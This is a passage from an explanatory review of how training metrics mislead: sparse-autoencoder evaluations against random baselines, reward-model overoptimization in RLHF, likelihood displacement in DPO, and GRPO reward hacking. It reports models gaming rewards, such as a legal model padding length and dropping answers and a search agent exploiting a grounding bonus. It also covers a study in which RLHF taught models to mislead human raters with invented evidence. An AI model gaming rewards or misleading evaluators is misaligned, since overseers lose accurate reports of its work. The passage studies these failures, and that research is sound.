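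They trained TopK SAEs on all of these and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Their main interpretability test, called fuzzing, gives a language model a latent's description and some passages with tokens marked. The model then judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the model ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

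For Pythia-6.9b, the scores of the trained and randomized models overlapped. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The pattern held in further runs on Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m with ten times as much SAE training data. A high average score on this test is therefore little evidence that an SAE has found something the language model learned.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control that kept the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random embedding each time it appeared, so that "cat" had no consistent representation. This control's interpretability scores were close to chance. The test can therefore produce low scores, but it detected consistent information about tokens, which a random network also passes on.

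#### Why token entropy separated them

Many latents in randomized models responded to a single token. One in Pythia-6.9b fired on "Stark", whether it appeared in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" or "Tony Stark". Such a latent is easy to describe in principle, but a model can produce it without understanding the text.

To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated a latent most strongly and calculated the share *p* of its total activation that fell on each distinct token. The entropy is then

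*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

with one term for each token. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and didn't show this rise. The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. But entropy and interpretability together separated all three. Latents in the noise control had high entropy and poor descriptions. In the randomized models, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description tended to be. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. These latents are good evidence of learned concepts,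 but the average score doesn't show them.

#### Objections and earlier results

Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that did find a gap between trained and random models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that automated interpretability clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, the smallest randomized models scored relatively poorly, and the gap between randomized and trained models narrowed as the models grew.

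Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful concepts in a board game needn't be rare, whereas a particular concept in language usually appears in only a few places. If the text already has a sparse structure, a random network may preserve it. Suppose the input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a list of mostly zero feature values and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but leaves the same few features active. If so, an SAE trained on a random model may be finding real structure that comes from the text rather than from training. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

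*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post that calls the loss of interest in SAEs an overcorrection, argues that these results mostly show how poor automated interpretability still is. This is partly true, since the automatic description of the "Stark" latent, as people or entities with authority over something, was wrong. But better descriptions wouldn't solve the problem, because an accurate description of that latent, "fires on the token Stark", would presumably raise the random model's score. Researchers also need to measure what kind of concept a latent represents, as token entropy begins to do.

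A separate problem with averaging over randomly chosen latents is that a latent that fires constantly and makes no sense counts no more than one that hardly ever fires. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has experimented with weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

### Scores that get worse with training

A measure of SAE quality should improve as the SAE trains. Chanin found that two measures in SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE tests, don't meet this requirement. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the latents most associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether related classifiers still work. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores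 fell during training.

Chanin also applied these measures to SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. With the standard setting of ten removed latents, a perfect SAE scored lower on the bias-removal test than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted perturbation scores had almost no correlation with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true features. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

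Sparse probing did much better, with a correlation of between 0.48 and 0.87 with the same ground truth on tasks that involved only features the SAE had room to learn. But it hit a ceiling on the easiest tasks, where accuracy using 16 latents was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though their average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A single run of most benchmarks is close to useless for comparing SAEs that differ only slightly. When Chanin trained four similar designs with three seeds each, each seed produced a different top-scoring design on several of the measures.

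### Testing whether SAEs are useful

Researchers can also test whether SAEs help with some practical task, rather than whether they find the true features. A random baseline matters less here, because SAEs should be compared with whatever simple method people would otherwise use.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind published a test of classifiers that detect harmful requests to a Gemma chat model. The requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's restrictions. The team trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others, because they expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. A classifier using only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training set.

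An ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation, generalized better than the probes on SAE latents, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

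The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. Performance fell by only 0.0018 on prompts like those in training, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had left out information that hardly mattered until the data changed. Neither a reconstruction curve nor an ordinary held-out test would have shown this.

After these and other negative results, DeepMind's team made basic SAE research a lower priority. They still think SAEs are useful for some things but recommend that researchers spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

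Sam Marks, who had worked on using SAEs to remove gender bias from a classifier, objected that the test didn't measure what it was supposed to. Even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalize better, because that depends on whether classifiers built from a few concepts generalize better. A member of the team replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but that such a large gap suggested the SAE hadn't found the right concepts. I think both points have some force, but Marks's is a good reason not to judge whether SAEs find features by this one test alone. The team admitted that, in hindsight, it was less sure an ideal SAE should do better.

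Broader studies of probing reach similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists a few earlier successes, such as preventing a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data is scarce, but notes that each study covers a single example, with baselines of varying rigour. In its own experiments, SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team tried hard to find a strong baseline.

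SAEs did help the DeepMind team find faults in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this and similar flaws before comparing the methods, and these corrections probably helped the linear probes as well. Simpler methods can also find such flaws, so this is evidence that SAEs are useful for exploring data, but not that they are uniquely good at it.

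### Steering and the reply to AxBench

Researchers also use SAEs to steer models by holding a latent at a high value while the model writes, which should make the text include the latent's concept. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests how well this works. A language model rates each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives 0. Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, and that asking for the concept in the prompt works best.

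In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels were part of the problem. AxBench used automatically generated descriptions of the latents from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents whose activity matched a tag, filtered out unreliable matches and kept the 50 best. They also chose a steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all.

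With these changes, steering scores on several forums were about equal to AxBench's score for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still below the score for prompting. The paper's full title includes the claim that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", which is true of some baselines but not of prompting, the simplest one.

The comparison with LoRA is also indirect, because LoRA's score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting improved on the new concepts too, possibly because they were simpler, and LoRA might have done the same. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the rating for including the concept was now nearly as high for SAE steering as for prompting, which simpler concepts alone wouldn't explain. The latents they selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia labels. These results are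 fairly good evidence that some latents have the effects their labels suggest, and that AxBench's choice of latents made SAEs score lower than they could have.

This result doesn't show that a typical latent works this well, because the method picks the 50 best matches. It also needs labelled data to find them, whereas one of the main attractions of SAEs was that they could discover concepts without labels.

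### Which claims survive

SAEs learn more than random directions provide. Trained SAEs reconstruct activations better than every frozen version, and some latents in trained models respond consistently to concepts expressed in many different words. The claims that some latents can steer a model and that SAEs can help people notice patterns in data have also held up. The much stronger claim that an SAE gives a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts has not held up, and Smith and colleagues doubt that such a list exists.

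Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three frozen versions on the same data and report the gap on each measure separately. The gaps to the two fully frozen versions are easier to interpret than the gap to the soft-frozen version, whose decoder can still learn a lot.

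## Learning from human feedback: predicted reward rises after true reward has peaked

Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations well while missing the true features. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to make language models more helpful, has a similar problem. Its main curve shows the reward that a second network predicts, which can keep rising after the model's answers start to get worse.

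### From comparisons to a reward curve

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already trained on example answers. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the one they prefer. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices. Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

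σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 2 means 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now called the policy, to get higher scores from the reward model or, in some runs, from a hand-written rule. Nobody has to rate the new answers, which makes long training runs affordable. But the policy soon produces answers unlike the ones people compared, and the reward model may score these inaccurately.

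To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The policy π then maximizes

(average of *r*) − *β* × KL(π‖π₀).

The KL divergence is the sum, over all possible answers *y*, of π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)). It is 0 if the policy hasn't changed. If the starting policy chose equally between two answers and the trained one picks the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

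During a run, developers watch the average predicted reward and the KL divergence from the initial policy. If the reward climbs while the divergence stays moderate, the policy is learning to score higher on the reward model without changing much. To find out whether people would prefer the policy's new answers, developers would have to collect fresh human comparisons at successive checkpoints.

### The gold-reward experiment

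Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the people with a model. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They used it to make 100,000 comparisons between answers, held out 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

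They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n* sampling. Best-of-*n* doesn't change the model's weights. The model writes *n* answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The KL divergence for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0 for one sample, about 5.9 for 1,000 and about 10 for 60,000.

With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold score *R* well:

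- best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The starting policy scores 0. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy, and this *β* is unrelated to the *β* in the penalty. Roughly, *α* sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and *β* sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

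For best-of-*n*, the slope of the curve is *α* − 2*βd*. It reaches zero at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), where the true reward is *α*²/(4*β*). With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (the peak) |
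| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few samples. The peak is broad, so stopping anywhere between 150 and 22,000 samples gives at least 96% of the best possible reward. In this example, the answers become worse than the starting policy's only when the KL divergence passes 25.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold scores accurately. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, so the gold scores, which developers can't normally see, followed the more regular curve.

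This pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers, ranked by proxy score, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was back up to 0.55. Someone who read the answers to only a few prompts could easily have misjudged where the gold score peaked.

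Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped, while repeating the same ones four times did not.

Changing the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. A larger penalty raised the predicted reward at a given divergence, which would have made the run look better than it was. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for similar progress, so a value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

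### Why noise alone doesn't explain the decline

One might expect any noisy score to behave this way when it is optimized. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates will on average be worse players than their height suggests. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted Goodhart effects into four types and called this one regressional.

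Gao and colleagues worked out how much harm it can do. Suppose the proxy score is *X* + *Z*, where *X* is the true reward, *Z* is independent noise, and both are normally distributed around 0. The expected true reward of an answer with proxy score *s* is then

*s* × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

If the two variances are equal, a proxy score of 4 means an expected true reward of 2, and a proxy score of 6 means 3. The gap grows as the proxy score rises, but the expected true reward never falls. Noise of this kind can explain a widening gap between the two curves, but not the decline in true reward seen in the experiment.

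Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in all the training comparisons, the reward model would favour length, and the policy would keep adding words after they stopped helping. In causal Goodhart, length and quality go together only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer doesn't improve it. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do. The extremal explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately from the others.

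Noise in the proxy can cause true reward to decline if the noise has a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually returns the average true value to its starting level. This result fits the distinction in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* between a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, and a strong form, where it does harm.

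Heavy tails also make the KL curve misleading. Suppose the starting policy gives a particular worthless answer one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer at 1,000. If training raises the answer's frequency to 1%, average predicted reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.08. Developers would see a large gain in predicted reward from a policy that seemed to have barely changed.

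Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. The scores of ordinary generated text were roughly normal. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but the best were so improbable that using one 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Heavy-tailed noise therefore probably does not cause the declines in true reward seen so far, though future reward models may differ.

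### Proxies that are wrong but do no harm

A reward model can also be wrong without causing any decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the order of the answers, so best-of-*n* picks the same answers as it would with the true reward. To show overoptimization, researchers therefore need to see true reward fall while predicted reward rises, not just a gap between the two.

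Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible shapes for the true-reward curve under methods like best-of-*n*. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Their theorem allows all four, although they call the rise and then fall inevitable.

The theorem as stated is also too general, because it rules out more than one turning point for any bounded true reward. Suppose true quality goes from high to low to high to low as the proxy score increases, and each band of scores is far rarer than the one below it. As *n* grows, best-of-*n* moves through the bands in turn, so the true reward falls, rises and falls again. It is reasonable to expect a single peak when the relationship between proxy and true reward is simpler, and Khalaf and colleagues use that expectation to tune *n* on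 examples whose true reward is known.

True reward may also stay flat while predicted reward rises. Wahi reports a case from a production system that involved no weight training. A prompt change made the system use a judging model's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of its explanations that the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

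### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*).

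Once *K* exceeds about ln *M*, the comparisons no longer contain enough information to justify increasing *K* further. By this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify increasing *K* by only about 2.3 nats.

They tested the part about *M* with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached closely followed √ln *M*, with an R² (the share of variation that the fit explains) of 0.992. A fit to plain ln *M* had an R² of 0.990, so this result is little evidence for the square root over the plain logarithm. It does rule out growth in proportion to *M*, which had an R² of only 0.571. With the larger proxies, tests on exact labels gave clearer evidence for the square root.

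This can help developers think about how large a KL budget to set before a run. But the theory predicts only a limit on the gain, so the later fall in true reward still needs a separate explanation, such as extremal Goodhart. Aouad and colleagues also leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to later work.

### The same gap without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Its loss for one comparison is

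−ln σ(*β*(Δ₊ − Δ₋)),

where Δ₊ is the change since the start of training in the log-probability of the preferred answer, and Δ₋ is the change for the rejected one. Both are 0 at first, so the loss starts at ln 2, or 0.693. Here are two invented outcomes with *β* = 0.1:

| | Preferred answer, Δ₊ | Rejected answer, Δ₋ | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Run A | +3 | −3 | 6 | 0.437 |
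| Run B | −4 | −10 | 6 | 0.437 |

The runs have the same loss, but in run B the preferred answer has become about 55 times less likely (e⁴ ≈ 55). Probabilities must add up to 1, so some other answers have become more likely, and they may be ones that nobody compared. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that the loss constrains only the margin between the two answers.

Real runs often look like run B. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run in which GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, trained on 100 comparisons for 1,000 passes. The average log-probability of the preferred answers fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected answers fell from −259 to −437. The margin between them grew from 12 to 129, so the loss curve would have looked excellent. Once preferred answers start losing probability, they tend to keep losing it. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions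 of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass lost more in each of the next three.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They produced both kinds by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

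Their explanation is geometric. A language model scores each possible next word by comparing its internal state with a direction for that word. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes the state along the direction for "No" minus the direction for "Never". The subtraction largely cancels the negative meaning the two words share, so what remains can point towards words with a different or even opposite meaning.

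The same thing can happen with longer answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the comparisons whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answer.

A falling log-probability isn't always a bad sign. Developers often train the starting model on the preferred answers first, so almost any later change to the model will make those answers less likely on average. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality improved at first as the preferred answers became less likely, and got worse only later. The risk is probably greater where few answers are correct. *A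 Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to harm performance on mathematics and reasoning.

Rafailov and colleagues also looked for overoptimization in DPO and two similar methods. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge how often the summaries beat human-written ones. As models were allowed to move further from their starting point, their win rates rose to a peak and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most runs did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

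For models of the same size, the loss and the accuracy at telling preferred from rejected answers had almost no relationship with the win rate, so neither would have revealed the peak. The win rate is also a proxy, because it relies on GPT-4's judgments, but the training was not optimizing it.

### When the human check is itself a proxy

These results suggest asking people to judge the finished model's answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is enough in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three rewards: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and the score used in training, which approximates that person's judgement.

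The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs, and raters had ten minutes to test them. For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general human preferences and one on judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

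Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Experiment | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
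| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters were no less careful with the trained model than with the original. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, and its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled raters far less often, which they took as a sign that their training code worked.

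Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious faults in that code, described in their ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran the passage experiment with the general reward model, they at first got the same pattern: predicted reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policy was giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The code had cut every passage to 482 tokens, which removed the information needed to answer in about 86–88% of cases, so the policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded.

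They then gave both models the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell. The missing text explains most of the lost improvement, but not all of the difference between the two studies.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran only one of the three experiments and used no human raters. The first author of the original study told them that the reward model's limited view was deliberate, because judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other help. In the programming experiment, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense programs. Nobody has rerun that experiment with these faults fixed.

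The original study is still good evidence that human approval can rise without correctness, since its raters approved more wrong answers. It is much weaker evidence that this happens in a well-built RLHF run. Predicted reward rose in both versions of the passage experiment, but accuracy fell slightly in the faulty version and rose by 23 points in the corrected one.

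## A legal model and a search agent: steady reward, fewer correct answers

Developers sometimes replace the reward model with a hand-written scoring rule. They can see exactly what earns points, but the rule can still leave out what they want. In two runs from 2026, one on legal questions and one on questions that need a search, the reward rose or held steady while the model gave fewer correct answers. Both runs used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

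### How GRPO scores an answer

A reward of 0.7 means little by itself, because it could be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Older methods train a second network to predict what score to expect. GRPO does without one. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight or sixteen, and a program gives each a reward. The advantage of answer *i* is then

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

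Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in answers with a negative advantage. A cap limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and there is usually a KL penalty as well.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of four attempts at a maths problem with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Here is an invented group in which the reward is simply the number of words divided by 100:

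| Answer to a yes-or-no question | Words | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer alone | 2 | 0.02 | −0.91 | −1.30 |
| Short explanation, correct answer | 60 | 0.60 | −0.33 | −0.47 |
| Longer explanation, wrong answer | 120 | 1.20 | +0.27 | +0.39 |
| Long discussion, no answer | 190 | 1.90 | +0.97 | +1.39 |

The update moves the policy towards the discussion that never answers the question. If the reward per word were ten times larger, the differences and the standard deviation would also be ten times larger, so the advantages would stay the same. If all four rewards were equal, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group, which is one reason the loss in GRPO can stay at zero.

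### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, built a reward that ignored correctness altogether. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The prompt told the model to end its response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward was

*r* = 1.0 *C* + 0.7 *T* + 0.3 *W*,

where *C*, *T* and *W* stand for citations, legal terms and length in words. Each is the number of standard deviations above or below the starting model's average, with a limit of 3 in either direction.

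During training, the smoothed reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4.

Accuracy fell mostly because the model stopped giving answers, not because it gave more wrong ones. The share of responses with a readable answer line fell from 0.900 to 0.109. This alone would have brought overall accuracy down to 0.061 if accuracy on answered questions had stayed at its original 0.556. Accuracy on answered questions rose to 0.657, but based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller test of 84 questions, it fell from 54.2% to 20% (one right answer out of five), so it's unclear whether the model's legal ability changed.

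The answer line was supposed to come last, and it disappeared as the responses grew to fill the available space. The responses averaged 136 tokens at step 5 and 250 over the second half of training, and they ended at exactly 256, the maximum allowed. The reward for length kept increasing up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens.

Length had the smallest weight in the reward but changed the most, from an average of 107 words to 193. GRPO's scaling probably contributed to this. Before training, the average response had only 0.06 citations and 0.09 legal terms, so the responses within many groups probably differed in little except length. In such groups, the scaling cancels out length's weight of 0.3, as in the example above.

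### A correctness curve that stayed flat

Sahoo and Shenk logged correctness during training but did not use it in the reward. They scored a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0. The correctness curve stayed close to zero throughout, so it did not show that anything had gone wrong.

The test results show why. Before training, the model got 50% of the questions right and 40% wrong, for an average score of +0.10. Afterwards it got 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, averaging about +0.04. Accuracy fell by 43 points, but the average score hardly moved, because a model that guesses and a model that never answers both score about 0. Plotting the share of responses in the same log that scored exactly 0 would have shown that the model was answering fewer questions.

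### Unwilling to answer, or out of space?

Sahoo and Shenk offer two explanations for the missing answers. The model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or the 256-token limit may have cut off answers it would otherwise have given. Letting the trained model write longer responses could show which explanation is right. If the answer line comes back, the limit was responsible, but if responses end naturally without one, the model has learned to leave it out. They left this test to later work.

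The paper's full title calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", which fits only the first reading. The paper also offers a proof that never answering is the best strategy under a reward like this one, but the proof shows less than that. It assumes that a response can have the same citations, legal terms and length with or without an answer, and both versions then earn the same reward. Abstaining earns more only when a long response without an answer is compared with a short response that has one. The reward therefore increases with length and does not depend on whether the response contains an answer, until the length limit means that the answer line takes space from the rest of the response. The cut-off would be enough to explain the result without any preference for abstaining.

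### Diagnostics that repeated the reward

Sahoo and Shenk had also designed a warning measure, the confidence theater score, to track how lawyerly a response looks, whether or not it is right. It combines citations, legal terms and length into a number between 0 and 1. Their scaling made one more citation raise the score only as much as 1.6 more words, so in practice the score measured length. By their formula, a 108-word response with no citations or legal terms scores 0.90.

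The average score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 during training. By the end nearly every response scored about 0.99, so the score could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Better scaling would have spread the scores out, but it would not have fixed the main problem, that the reward used the same three features. The score would also rise in a run where longer, better-cited answers really were more accurate, so the rise has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of failure.

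A second diagnostic, the citation plausibility rate, had a similar fault. It averages the share of citations in each response that look well formed, counting a response without citations as 0. In the 84-question test, all 12 case names that the software found after training passed, since a name needed only two parties of at least three letters each. One, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times. The average was only 0.107 because most responses contained no citation that the software could detect. A curve of this rate would mostly have tracked how many responses contained a citation, which the reward already encouraged. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the reward, and that citations need checking against a database of real cases.

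### A search agent with points for good habits

A reward can include correctness and still go wrong. Verma trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. When the reward depended only on correctness, the agent often answered from memory instead of searching. Verma therefore added terms for good search habits:

- **Correctness:** F1, here the overlap in words between the agent's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1.
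- **Grounding:** a bonus when words in the answer also appear in the retrieved passages.
- **Cost:** a penalty for each search.
- **Redundancy:** a penalty for repeating similar searches.
- **Invalid actions:** a penalty for malformed calls to the search tool.

The reward was a weighted sum of these five terms, so the agent could earn the grounding bonus and avoid the penalties even when its answer was wrong. Its average exact-match accuracy (the share of answers that match the reference exactly) fell from 26.8% at about step 500 to 19.9% by step 1,000, when the training reward was about 0.50.

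The log only partly fits Verma's description of the exploit, which was that the agent searched a lot and produced answers that looked well supported. At step 1,000, about 88% of answers were grounded, but the agent made only about one search per question. It seems to have learned to search once and give an answer that matched whatever it found, which would earn the bonus and avoid most of the penalties.

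Around step 1,302 the run collapsed, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. The second collapse is good evidence that the limit wasn't the root cause, but weaker evidence for Verma's explanation, the structure of the reward. In a later run that kept the plain sum but added a method for stabilizing exploration, performance declined without a collapse. The sum may therefore explain the lost accuracy better than the collapse.

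The drop in accuracy is a little uncertain. Verma's early tests used about 36 questions per dataset. If these two averages came from tests of that size on six datasets, the margin of error on the difference would be seven or eight points, about as large as the drop.

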